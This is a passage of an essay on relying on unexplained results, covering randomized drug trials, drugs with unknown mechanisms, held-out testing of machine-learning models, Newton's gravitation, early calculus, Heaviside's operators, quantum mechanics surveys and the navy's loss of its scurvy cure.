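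Bohr could also work out what should happen under other conditions. Observers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series in some stars but never more than 12 in laboratory tubes. In Bohr's model the size of the electron's orbit grows with the square of the state's number, so an atom in state 33 is very large and can exist only where the gas is extremely thin. A star can have enough of this thin gas around it to produce visible light, but a tube cannot hold enough. Bohr also explained some lines, including a set from the star ζ Puppis, that physicists had generally credited to hydrogen although they did not fit Balmer's series. He showed that a helium nucleus with a single electron should produce them, because helium's nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's.

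Bohr had no deeper reason for his assumptions. He admitted that the rule about frequency contradicted ordinary ideas about electricity and magnetism, and defended it because it seemed necessary to account for the experiments. So he explained Balmer's result with something that was itself unexplained, which is common. In the 1920s physicists replaced his orbits with quantum mechanics but kept the formula for the energies. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, Balmer's reputation rose once Bohr had shown why Balmer's formula worked.

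### How a trial shows that a drug works

A formula like Balmer's needs a quantity that comes out the same every time, but headaches vary. Most go away without treatment, some people recover faster than others, and those who choose to take a pill may differ from those who don't. One person feeling better after taking aspirin is therefore weak evidence that the drug works.

In a comparative trial, researchers give a treatment to some people and not to others, and chance decides who gets it. Suppose eight people have headaches. A researcher draws four names from a hat and gives those four aspirin. The other four get a dummy pill that looks the same, so that both groups have the same expectations. Two hours later, the four who took aspirin are well and the other four are not.

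If aspirin does nothing, each person would have felt the same with either pill. The four who recovered would have done so anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly those four. Only one of the 70 ways to draw four names from eight does this, so the chance of it happening by luck is 1 in 70. The same reasoning applies to larger trials, with much smaller odds.

The calculation assumes only that the researcher drew the names at random. She doesn't need to know what causes headaches, which kinds of people recover quickly, or what the pill contains. Random allocation tends to balance the groups on everything that could matter, including things nobody has thought of, and the calculation accounts for any imbalance that remains. Randomized trials therefore work well for drugs that nobody understands.

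A trial of aspirin for headaches can't show how the drug works. The researcher changes only whether a person swallows aspirin and records only whether the headache has gone. Her results could be the same whether aspirin acted on the brain, the nerves, or chemicals in the inflamed tissue.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and for about seven decades doctors used it against pain, fever and inflammation without knowing how it worked. At first the evidence was long experience, because randomised trials became standard only after the Second World War. But researchers did run randomised trials of aspirin before anyone could explain its effects. In 1954 a British committee reported a trial that had allocated patients with early rheumatoid arthritis to aspirin or to cortisone, then a celebrated new drug. After a year there was surprisingly little difference between the two groups.

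In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane explained how aspirin works. He was studying prostaglandins, substances that the body makes in damaged tissue and that promote inflammation, fever and sensitivity to pain. He showed that aspirin reduced prostaglandin production in ground-up guinea pig lung, and that larger doses reduced it more. This explained why aspirin reduces inflammation, fever and pain. It also explained why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, because prostaglandins help to protect the stomach lining.

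Biochemists later found that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that makes these substances. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, cannot make more of the enzyme, so a small daily dose weakens clotting for days. This was a good reason to think aspirin might help people with heart attacks, but trials were needed to show that it did. The largest, ISIS-2, reported in 1988 on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those assigned to take aspirin had died of heart and blood-vessel causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of the others. With groups that large, a useless pill would produce such a gap less than once in a million trials.

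A result like this is an average over the people in the trial. It gives good grounds for treating similar patients, but much weaker grounds for saying which of them will benefit. The ISIS-2 researchers showed this by sorting their patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra. Nobody believes this, partly because doctors know from outside the trial roughly how aspirin works, and date of birth has nothing to do with it. When nobody understands how a drug works, it is harder to tell which differences between patients to ignore.

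### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators rely on trials of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the process in the United States. A company gets permission to test a drug in people, runs trials in three phases with growing numbers of subjects, and sends the data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges whether the drug is safe and effective. According to *Drug target ontology to classify and integrate drug discovery data*, the FDA does not require companies to show which target in the body the drug acts on. It has approved many drugs whose mechanism or target was unknown, according to *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*.

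Every prescription drug has an official label that, according to the FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), contains the information needed for safe and effective use. The label has to describe the drug's mechanism of action if it is known, but otherwise the company can state that it is unknown. The label of dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug that the FDA approved in 2009, gives its mechanism as "unknown".

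Approving a drug because its mechanism seems clear can also go wrong. Aducanumab is an antibody designed to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It did clear the protein, but its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials early because they seemed unlikely to show any benefit, and later analyses of the data were inconsistent. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, recount how the American and European regulators responded. The FDA accepted the loss of amyloid as a stand-in for benefit and approved the drug in 2021, on condition that Biogen confirm the benefit later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused, partly because it saw too little evidence that removing amyloid helps patients. The EMA's position seems sounder, because aducanumab had a proposed mechanism but no clear benefit, unlike aspirin,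 whose benefit was known before its mechanism.

### How many drugs nobody can explain

Published estimates of the share of approved drugs with no known mechanism range from about 1 to about 30 per cent, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Some looked for a target, the molecule in the body or in a germ that the drug binds to in order to work, as in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) and *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016). Lau and Seifert sorted new approvals by mechanism, with a category for unclear ones. Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013), in *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, read drug labels and classed each mechanism as known, hypothesised or unknown.

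| Count | Drugs covered | What was missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues | 1,382 approved drugs in one database | a plausible target, after a search of the literature | 13 drugs, about 1% |
| Santos and colleagues | 1,669 drugs, nearly all FDA-approved | a target the curators could assign | about 90 drugs, 5% |
| Lau and Seifert, EMA | 424 new drugs, 2013–2023 | a clear mechanism | 12 drugs, 3% |
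| Lau and Seifert, FDA | 583 new drugs, 2013–2023 | a clear mechanism | 49 drugs, 8% |
| Araujo and colleagues | 902 new drugs, 1980–2012 | a mechanism given as known on the label | about 31% |

Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues checked earlier estimates that 7 per cent of drugs had no known target and up to 18 per cent had no well-defined mechanism. They used a program that compares a drug's chemical structure with those of molecules known to bind to each of more than 2,500 targets. It suggested targets for many supposedly unexplained drugs, and the researchers often found these targets already reported in the literature, so part of the apparent ignorance came from overlooking published work. The same happened with a list of drugs approved worldwide, where the share without a known target fell from 25 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent.

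The recorded mechanism of a drug can be wrong. Reference works listed the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide as acting on histamine and muscarinic receptors. Researchers found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and when they tested the drug, it had no substantial effect on either type of receptor. But it bound to other receptors, including dopamine receptors, an accepted target for drugs against vomiting.

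The label count probably understates how many mechanisms are known. Araujo and colleagues found no anti-inflammatory or antirheumatic drug whose label gave the mechanism as known. Yet this group includes close relatives of aspirin, whose mechanism Vane's discovery explains. Their labels tend to say that the mechanism is not completely understood but may involve prostaglandins, so a strict reader will not count it as known. Only about 20 per cent of nervous-system drugs had a known mechanism, which is more worrying because the doubt about many drugs in this group goes well beyond cautious wording.

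Santos and colleagues' figure of 5 per cent is probably the best estimate of the share of all drugs whose target is unknown. Among recent American approvals, about one in twelve has no clear mechanism. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA's figure is higher than Europe's because the FDA tolerates more uncertainty. That may be so, but 32 of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms were approved only in the United States, and companies do not always apply in Europe, or at the same time, so the difference may partly reflect where and when they applied.

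These figures understate how much remains unexplained, because knowing a drug's target doesn't fully explain its effects. Santos and colleagues assigned antipsychotic drugs to one or two receptors in the brain, but the drugs also bind strongly to several others, and nobody has established what those contribute. A known target can also explain one of a drug's effects but not another. Clemastine, an antihistamine also taken for coughs, had a well-known target that explained why it sedates people and relieves itching, but not how it affects coughs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues then showed that it binds to a different receptor linked to coughing.

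### Testing on data held back

Vogel's and Huggins's lines were a good test of Balmer's formula because he had not used them to make it. People who build machine-learning models create such tests deliberately. Suppose a team has 11,000 photographs of moles, each with a laboratory diagnosis of cancerous or harmless. The team first chooses 1,000 at random and sets them aside. A training procedure then adjusts a program until it does well on the other 10,000. Finally, the team runs the finished program once on the 1,000 it set aside, and the program gets 900 right.

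They need the locked photographs because a program could get all 10,000 right just by storing them with their diagnoses, and still be useless for a new mole. Similarly, the cubic equation matched four hydrogen lines exactly but missed the fifth by hundreds of ångströms.

The held-back score comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the held-back cases are independent random draws from some population, and the program's true accuracy on that population is p, then a result of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding says that

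chance that the held-back score differs from p by more than t ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²)

where N is the number of held-back cases. For N = 1,000 and t = 0.05 this is about 1.3 per cent. So the team can be fairly confident that the program is between 85 and 95 per cent accurate on moles like these. Nothing in the formula refers to how the program works. It applies equally to a simple rule, to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, or to a trained pigeon.

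That makes the method useful for opaque models, but a high score doesn't by itself show that a program can detect cancer. If 90 per cent of the photographs show harmless moles, a program that calls every mole harmless will score 90 per cent, so the team has to check separately how many cancers the program misses. The score also doesn't show which features of the photographs the program relies on.

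The guarantee fails if the held-back cases are not independent of how the program was built or chosen. If a thousand programs guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will probably get about 65 right by luck, and a team that publishes only that one will seem to have found something. Repeatedly adjusting a single program to improve its held-back score has a similar effect, more slowly. The program may also do well by recognising a patient's skin if some of that patient's photographs are in each pile. Putting all of each patient's photographs in the same pile prevents this.

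The hardest assumption to check is that new cases will resemble the old ones. Choosing the held-back photographs at random makes them resemble the training ones, but next year's patients may come from another clinic with another camera, or have skin colours that were rare in the collection.

The value of testing a forecast on held-back data depends on which data are held back. A harbour master who logs the tides for twenty years records about 14,000 high waters. If he holds back a random thousand, nearly every one has neighbours in the log half a day before and after, and he can estimate it well by averaging them. He cannot forecast next month's tides this way, because he will have no later tides to average. He should instead hold back the last two years and forecast them from the first eighteen. If he does well, he has evidence that the pattern lasts from year to year, but not that it would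 hold after the channel was dredged, because the held-back tides came up the old channel too.

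## How scientists used theories they could not justify

Balmer's formula covered one family of spectral lines, and Bohr explained it 28 years later. Scientists have also relied on whole theories, some for much longer, without a satisfactory account of why they worked. They could do this because they had rules for calculating, a sense of when the rules were reliable, and independent ways to check the answers. Newton's gravitation, the early calculus, Oliver Heaviside's operators and quantum mechanics are examples, though the answers were much easier to check in some cases than in others.

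### Newton's gravitation

In the *Principia* (1687) Isaac Newton argued that every body attracts every other. The force is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. From this law he worked out the orbits of the planets, the paths of comets and the main features of the tides. But he could not explain how the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space.

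Most leading thinkers of the time saw this as a serious gap because they held that bodies change each other's motion only by touching, a view called the mechanical philosophy. René Descartes had therefore supposed that a vortex, a huge whirlpool of fine matter, carries the planets round the Sun. This mechanism was easy to picture, but Descartes had not derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion from it.

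In the *General Scholium*, added to the second edition of the *Principia* in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity. "I frame no hypotheses," he wrote, and "to us it is enough" that gravity exists and acts by the laws he had given. But he said that any cause would have to reach the centres of the Sun and planets without weakening, and act on the whole quantity of matter in a body. This counted against the usual explanations, in which a fluid pushed on a body's surface.

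In private Newton was nearly as uneasy as his critics. In a 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, which Merz (1906) prints, he wrote that the cause of gravity "is what I do not pretend to know". In another letter he called absurd the idea that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing in between. Scholars still dispute whether he rejected all action at a distance or only the idea that matter attracts by its own nature.

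Leibniz made the best-known objection in 1716, in his last paper to Samuel Clarke, who was defending Newton. Clarke had suggested that attraction might work by some invisible, non-mechanical means, and that it was natural because it was regular and constant. Leibniz replied that nothing is natural unless the natures of the things involved can explain it. He concluded that attraction was either a "perpetual Miracle" or a false idea, an "occult Quality" (1717 English version, The Newton Project). Medieval philosophers had used occult qualities, or hidden powers, to explain how things behave. Molière mocked such explanations with a doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

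The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* quotes a reply to Leibniz that Newton drafted but never published. Newton wrote that hardness and inertia, like attraction, had no mechanical explanation, yet nobody called them occult. A mechanical explanation has to start from some properties of bodies, and it can't explain those properties. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Leibniz, who could say that size and shape are clear in themselves and attraction is not. It does show that having no explanation for a property is a poor reason to deny that bodies have it.

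Newton's other argument was that vortices did not match the observed motions of planets and comets. Kepler had found that a planet slows down as it moves away from the Sun, so that its line to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A fluid carrying the planet would have to slow down in the same way, so its period, the time it takes to go round once, would grow as the square of the distance. But Kepler had also found that, from one planet to another, the period grows only as the distance to the power 3/2. At four times the distance, the fluid would take 16 times as long to go round under the first rule but 8 times as long under the second. Comets were a further problem because they cross the planets' region in all directions, apparently undisturbed by any vortex.

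Newton told Leibniz in 1693 that he would not object if someone explained gravity by a fine fluid that did not disturb the motions of the planets and comets, but nobody managed to do so. John Locke had written that bodies act only by impact, but he changed his mind after reading the *Principia*. He still found attraction "inexplicable by us, though made evident to us by experience", and accepted it as a principle.

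Many people on the Continent resisted Newton's law of gravitation for decades. The strongest argument against them was that the law kept giving numbers that astronomers could check. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut and two other mathematicians used it to calculate how fast the Moon's orbit should turn and got about half the observed rate. Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law, but in 1749 he found that he had dropped small terms too early in his own calculation. A fuller calculation gave nearly the right rate. He then worked out with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet that Edmond Halley had expected to return. They forecast that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, about a month earlier than forecast, after an orbit of some 76 years.

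Albert Einstein's general relativity explained how gravity works in 1915. Mass curves space and time, and changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. Scientists had by then used Newton's law for 228 years without an explanation for it. The law is a very good approximation to general relativity when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Leibniz was right that the Sun does not act on the Earth across a distance with nothing in between, but he was wrong to think that gravity is a push from a fluid.

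### Infinitesimals

Newton and Leibniz both also invented the calculus, which lets people find slopes, areas and rates of change. Its early users relied on infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary number but not quite zero. To find the slope of the curve y = x² at some point, they moved along by a tiny amount, o, and divided the rise by the distance moved:

((x + o)² − x²) / o = (2xo + o²) / o = 2x + o

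Then they dropped o, because it was too small to matter, and got 2x. At x = 3 the slope is 6.

George Berkeley objected to this method in *The Analyst* (1734). Dividing by o is allowed only if o is not zero, but dropping o afterward gives an exact answer only if o is zero. A mathematician who switches to the second assumption cannot keep a result that depended on the first. If o is zero from the start, the calculation is 0/0, which is undefined. Berkeley, who became a bishop that year, called the vanishing quantities "ghosts of departed quantities". He thought that mathematicians who accepted them had no right to mock the mysteries of religion.

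He did not deny that the answers were right, and he tried to work out why. He suggested that two mistakes cancel. His example was a general parabola, but numbers make it easier to follow. The curve y² = 4x passes through the point x = 1, y = 2, where the slope is 1. If y increases by 0.2, x increases by 0.21, because 2.2²/4 = 1.21.

- The usual method treats the short piece of curve as if it were part of the tangent, the straight line that just touches the curve. But the tangent rises by 0.21 over this distance and the curve by only 0.2, so this makes the rise 0.01 too small.
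- The method also calculates the rise from the equation and drops the square of the small quantity. The exact relation is 4 × rise + rise² = 4 × 0.21. Without the square, the rise comes out as 0.21, which is 0.01 too large.

The errors cancel exactly at every point of every such parabola. Berkeley compared someone who relies on this to a person who walks blindfold and reaches the truth without knowing how. The comparison is fair but slightly exaggerated, because the mathematicians could check their results. They could check a slope by taking a small ordinary number for o. With o = 0.001, the slope of x² at 3 comes out as 6.001, close to the exact value of 6. They could also compare areas with those Archimedes had found by geometry, and calculated planetary orbits with observations.

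Mathematicians had also learned to ignore an infinitesimal only when it was added to something infinitely larger that stays in the calculation. In the calculation above, nobody drops o before dividing, because that would leave 0. This rule is reliable for the slopes of ordinary curves but much less reliable for infinite sums, where mathematicians ran into trouble. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published an argument that the sum of infinitely many unbroken curves is always an unbroken curve, and five years later Niels Henrik Abel gave an exception.

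According to the Mathematical Association of America, Berkeley's attack helped to prompt Colin Maclaurin and others to work on the foundations. The lasting repair came in the nineteenth century, mainly from Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass, who used limits. In their approach, o is always an ordinary number and never zero. The slope is the number that the ratio stays within any chosen distance of, provided o is small enough. For x², the ratio 2x + o differs from 2x by exactly o, so it stays within a millionth of 2x if o is smaller than a millionth. This gives a slope of 2x without dropping o from the ratio.

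In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson used mathematical logic to give infinitesimals a rigorous basis too. He constructed a larger number system, the hyperreals, that contains the ordinary numbers and also positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, which he called its standard part. The slope of x² is the standard part of 2x + o, which is 2x. This removes Berkeley's contradiction, because o is never zero and the last step is a kind of rounding. Robinson also proved that a large class of statements about ordinary numbers carries over to the hyperreals, which explains why ordinary algebra with infinitesimals had worked for mathematicians nearly 300 years earlier.

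### Heaviside's operators

Oliver Heaviside was a self-taught English telegraph engineer who, in the 1880s and 1890s, developed a way of solving the equations of electric circuits by treating an instruction as if it were a number. A simple example is

dy/dt + ay = 1, with y = 0 at time t = 0

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y changes. In suitable units, y could be the current in a coil after an engineer connects a battery, and a the coil's resistance. Heaviside wrote p for d/dt, the instruction "find the rate of change", so the equation became (p + a)y = 1. Then he divided by p + a, as though p were an ordinary number, and expanded the result:

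y = 1/(p + a) = 1/p − a/p² + a²/p³ − …

Since p means finding the rate of change, he took 1/p to mean the reverse, adding up from time 0 (integration). Doing this to the constant 1 once gives t, doing it twice gives t²/2, and three times gives t³/6. So

y = t − at²/2 + a²t³/6 − … = (1 − e^(−at))/a

Here e is the number 2.718… that appears in formulas for steady growth and decay. The answer, y = (1 − e^(−at))/a, is correct, and anyone can check it without trusting the method. Its rate of change is e^(−at), and adding a times y gives e^(−at) + 1 − e^(−at) = 1, as the equation requires. At t = 0, y is 0.

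Mathematicians had good reasons to dislike the derivation. Dividing by "find the rate of change" has no obvious meaning. The expansion is valid for numbers only when a/p is between −1 and 1, and it makes no sense to ask whether an instruction is that small. Worse, the same algebra also allows an expansion in powers of p instead:

y = 1/(a + p) = 1/a − p/a² + p²/a³ − …

The rate of change of a constant is zero, so every term after the first disappears and y = 1/a. This satisfies the equation, but it is the value at which the current eventually settles, not its starting value of 0. The order of the operations also matters. Integrating 1 and then finding the rate of change gives 1, but finding the rate of change first gives 0, and integrating that still gives 0.

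Heaviside therefore needed judgement as well as algebra. He knew that the current in a coil cannot jump to its final value, so the second expansion could not be the whole answer. In problems about long cables, he met the square root of p, which seems to mean half of a differentiation. To fix its meaning, he used it to solve a problem that mathematicians had already solved by a standard method, then compared the two answers.

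In 1893 the Royal Society published two of Oliver Heaviside's papers on his operational calculus, but it rejected a third after an unfavourable report by the mathematician William Burnside. Heaviside was not much moved, and asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion.

From 1916 onwards, Thomas Bromwich, John Carson, Gustav Doetsch and others justified his results. The version that engineers now learn uses the Laplace transform, which converts a function of time, y(t), into a function Y of an ordinary number p:

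Y(p) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) y(t) dt

The same conversion turns dy/dt into pY − y(0), so if y starts at 0, finding a rate of change does become multiplying by p. The transform of the constant 1 is 1/p, so the equation becomes (p + a)Y = 1/p, and Y = 1/(p(p + a)). For every p larger than a, this equals 1/p² − a/p³ + a²/p⁴ − …, whose terms are the transforms of t, −at²/2 and a²t³/6, the first three terms of Heaviside's series.

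The transform also shows which of Heaviside's steps were safe. The starting value y(0) appears in the formula, so an equation whose solution does not start at 0 needs an extra term. The other expansion, in powers of p, works only for p smaller than a, and its later terms are not the transforms of any ordinary functions. Heaviside had mostly learned from experience to avoid these mistakes, which students can now avoid by following a rule. In the 1950s the Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński justified the original method more directly. He built a system of fractions out of functions, much as ordinary fractions are built from whole numbers, and in this system dividing by p is legitimate.

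### Quantum mechanics

Physicists have used the fourth theory, quantum mechanics, since 1925 to calculate the behaviour of atoms, light and electronic chips. One of its extensions predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in a trillion. Yet physicists still do not agree on what quantum mechanics describes.

Physicists agree on the rules for calculating, which an experiment with two slits can illustrate. A physicist sends electrons one at a time towards a plate with two slits, and a screen behind it records where each one lands. For each way the electron could reach a given spot, the theory gives a number called an amplitude. Suppose the amplitude is 0.1 for each slit. If nothing records which slit the electron used, the physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the sum, so the probability is 0.2² = 0.04. If a detector does record it, she squares each amplitude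 and then adds, so the probability is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. At another spot the amplitudes may be 0.1 and −0.1. With no detector the probability there is 0, although electrons would land there if only one slit were open.

Experiments confirm these patterns but do not settle what the electron does on the way. In 2025 *Nature* asked physicists whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reported that 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no, and 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

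A related difficulty is the measurement problem. Between measurements, an electron's wavefunction, the mathematical object that gives the amplitudes, changes smoothly according to Erwin Schrödinger's equation. At a measurement, physicists stop using that equation and calculate the probability of each result instead. The theory does not define exactly what counts as a measurement. This hardly matters in practice, because physicists get the same probabilities whether they switch rules at the detector or slightly beyond it.

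*Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and over 1,100 replied. The American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* ran a separate open survey the same summer, and *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the 1,675 replies. The two surveys used somewhat different categories, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Interpretation | Main idea | *Nature* | *Physics Magazine* |
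|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | an unmeasured particle has no definite properties; measurement gives it some | 36% | 35.7% |
| Epistemic, including QBism | the wavefunction describes someone's information or beliefs | 17% | 9.2% (QBism only) |
| Many worlds | every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot wave (Bohm) | particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% | 5.8% |
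| Spontaneous collapse | the wavefunction sometimes settles into one state by itself | 4% | 6.5% |

Neither group is a random sample of physicists. Fewer than one in ten of the people *Nature* contacted replied, and according to Gizmodo a fifth of the people in the other survey called themselves "science enthusiasts". The results depend heavily on who answers. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025) describes a poll at a 2013 meeting where 63 per cent chose Bohm's interpretation and 4 per cent Copenhagen. In a 2016 survey of 149 physicists at eight universities, 39 per cent chose Copenhagen and 36 per cent had no preference. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but none of the broad surveys has found anything close to agreement. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a range of views in every generation.

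Only 24 per cent of the physicists who answered *Nature*'s survey thought that their favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct. The others called it adequate or useful in some circumstances. People who chose the same interpretation did not always mean the same thing by it. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29 per cent said that the wavefunction is something real and 63 per cent that it is only information about probabilities. The philosopher Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that some of the survey's categories were misleading, which may partly explain the disagreement.

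Of the physicists surveyed, 86 per cent thought it valuable to interpret the mathematics in physical or intuitive terms. The main interpretations predict nearly the same experimental results, so experiments have given physicists little reason to choose between them. However, tests based on the work of John Bell have ruled out accounts in which particles both have definite properties before measurement and are affected only by their immediate surroundings. Experimenters can also test spontaneous-collapse theories, which change Schrödinger's equation slightly, and so far they have found no sign of the change.

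### Limits of the comparison

People could check the answers of all four theories by waiting for a comet, measuring a slope, putting a solution back into its equation or counting electrons, without knowing why the theories worked. The rules were also short enough that a trained person could carry out each step by hand and gradually learn where the rules went wrong, as Clairaut and Heaviside did. This would be much harder with a rule that has a billion adjustable numbers.

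These theories lacked different things. The calculus and Heaviside's method lacked a proof, which mathematicians eventually supplied. Newton's theory of gravity did not explain what causes gravity, and physicists found an explanation only with a new theory of space and time. Physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics is missing anything. Three-quarters of respondents to *Nature*'s survey expect a more complete theory to replace it, but some who hold epistemic views think it is a mistake to ask what lies behind the wavefunction.

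These four are also famous partly because they succeeded. The same is true of the steam engine, which engineers improved for about a century before anyone had a good theory of it. These examples therefore don't show how often a useful theory without a justification turns out to be sound. Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the Earth at the centre and the planets moving on circles upon circles, predicted the planets' positions tolerably well for more than a thousand years. Its users also had rules, experience and observations of the sky to check them against, but they were wrong that the planets go round the Earth.

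## What goes wrong with unexplained results

Ptolemy's followers lost little by being wrong about the Earth, because their predictions were good enough for what they needed. Other mistakes with unexplained results have killed people. The British navy changed its cure for scurvy but continued to trust it as before. Most European obstetricians ignored a doctor in Vienna who had found a way to stop mothers dying, partly because he could not explain convincingly why it worked.

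### How the navy lost a cure

People get scurvy when their food contains too little vitamin C. Their gums swell, their teeth loosen, old wounds hurt again, and eventually they die. More than two million sailors may have died of it in the age of sail, according to *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022). Nobody knew about vitamins then. Vasco da Gama's sick crew recovered within six days of eating fresh oranges on the way to India, but later sailors found and forgot the cure several times.

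*Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of James Lind's 1753 treatise, describes the best-known test of scurvy remedies. In May 1747 Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, picked twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find. He lodged them together, fed them the same meals and gave each pair a different remedy.

| Daily remedy | What Lind saw |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
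| A quart of cider | Some improvement after two weeks |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Half a pint of sea water | No remarkable change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No remarkable change |

The fruit ran out after six days, while the other treatments went on for a fortnight. By modern standards, Lind's scurvy trial is weak evidence. He did not assign the treatments at random, and he gave the sea water to two of the worst patients. Even with random assignment and six useless remedies, the two best recoveries would fall in the same pair one time in 11, because the man who recovered best had one partner among the other eleven. The result was convincing mainly because the fruit worked so fast and many earlier sailors had reported the same thing.

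Lind blamed scurvy mainly on moist air and did not conclude that a lack of fruit caused it. John Bachstrom, a physician based in the Netherlands, had said in 1734 that the only cause was a lack of fresh vegetable food. Lind disagreed. As Hemilä recounts, he argued that if Bachstrom were right, ancient writers would have described scurvy in besieged towns, where people went without vegetables for months. He also argued that Highlanders ate no greens for five or six months of the year and seldom got it. His objections were reasonable, because he could not know that the body can live on its store of vitamin C for months.

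Lind also recommended a concentrate, made by heating fresh juice, that would keep on long voyages. He had tested whole fruit but never the concentrate. Heat destroys much of the vitamin, so it is unsurprising, according to the James Lind Library, that later observers could not detect any benefit from the concentrate.

The navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, after the physician Gilbert Blane and others pressed for it. The year before, HMS *Suffolk* had sailed to Madras in 23 weeks with a daily dose of juice in the sailors' grog, and nobody on board got scurvy. The nutrition scientist Harriette Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), describes the effect on the naval hospital at Haslar, which admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

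The navy knew that Mediterranean lemon juice prevented scurvy. It did not know which substance in the juice was responsible, so it could not tell which changes to the juice were safe. Many people thought the acid prevented scurvy, although sulphuric acid and vinegar had both failed in Lind's trial. In about 1860 the Admiralty switched to West Indian limes, which came from British plantations. Limes are more acidic than lemons, and people used "lemon" and "lime" for either fruit, so the change seemed harmless or even an improvement. Maciej Cegłowski writes in a 2010 essay on the site Idle Words that the lime juice also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes. Air destroys vitamin C, and copper speeds this up.

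For years nothing seemed to go wrong, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors soon got fresh food again. Then in 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice. Two men in a sledging party fell ill within days of leaving the ship, and within five weeks half the men were sick. Some of the crew who stayed on board and never missed their daily dose got scurvy too. Scurvy appears only after four to eight months of poor food, so the juice must have been ineffective all winter. An Admiralty commission could not explain the outbreak. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice instead had stayed nearly free of scurvy for two years in the Arctic.

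After this, doctors began to doubt the cure. On the Jackson–Harmsworth expedition of 1894–97, a sledging party ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed healthy, while the ship's crew ate salted and tinned meat, took lime juice every day and got scurvy. Two of the crew died. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was poisoning by bacteria in tainted meat and that the benefit of lime juice and similar remedies was "a delusion". His theory correctly implied that fresh meat would prevent scurvy, but fresh meat does so because it contains vitamin C.

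Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz with him to the Antarctic in 1901. His medical staff inspected every tin of food, but a sledging party still came back with scurvy after three weeks. Scott had the ship cleaned and aired, and served fresh seal meat and some cress that Koettlitz had grown, which cured the men. He also wanted to replace the preserved meat with seal on the next sledge journey. Fresh seal was too heavy, so he had it boiled repeatedly to drive off the water. The boiling destroyed the vitamin, and all three men on the journey got scurvy. It would have been sensible if tainted meat had caused the disease. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions also had scurvy when they died returning from the South Pole in 1912, though the evidence is circumstantial.

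The answer came from research on a different disease, ship beriberi, which the Norwegian government had asked Axel Holst to investigate among its sailors. In 1907 he and Theodor Frölich reported that guinea pigs fed on grain got a disease very like human scurvy, and that fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented and cured it. Their choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few mammals that cannot make vitamin C.

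Researchers could now test any food in a laboratory. In 1918 Chick and her colleagues reported in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. They also measured how much cooking and drying weakened cabbage, and found that dried leaves lost over 93 per cent of their value after two or three weeks. In the early eighteenth century an Austrian army surgeon had treated his troops for scurvy with dried herbs, and thousands died. Laboratory tests would have shown him that drying weakened the herbs, and shown the Admiralty that its limes were weaker than lemons.

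### Hand-washing in Vienna

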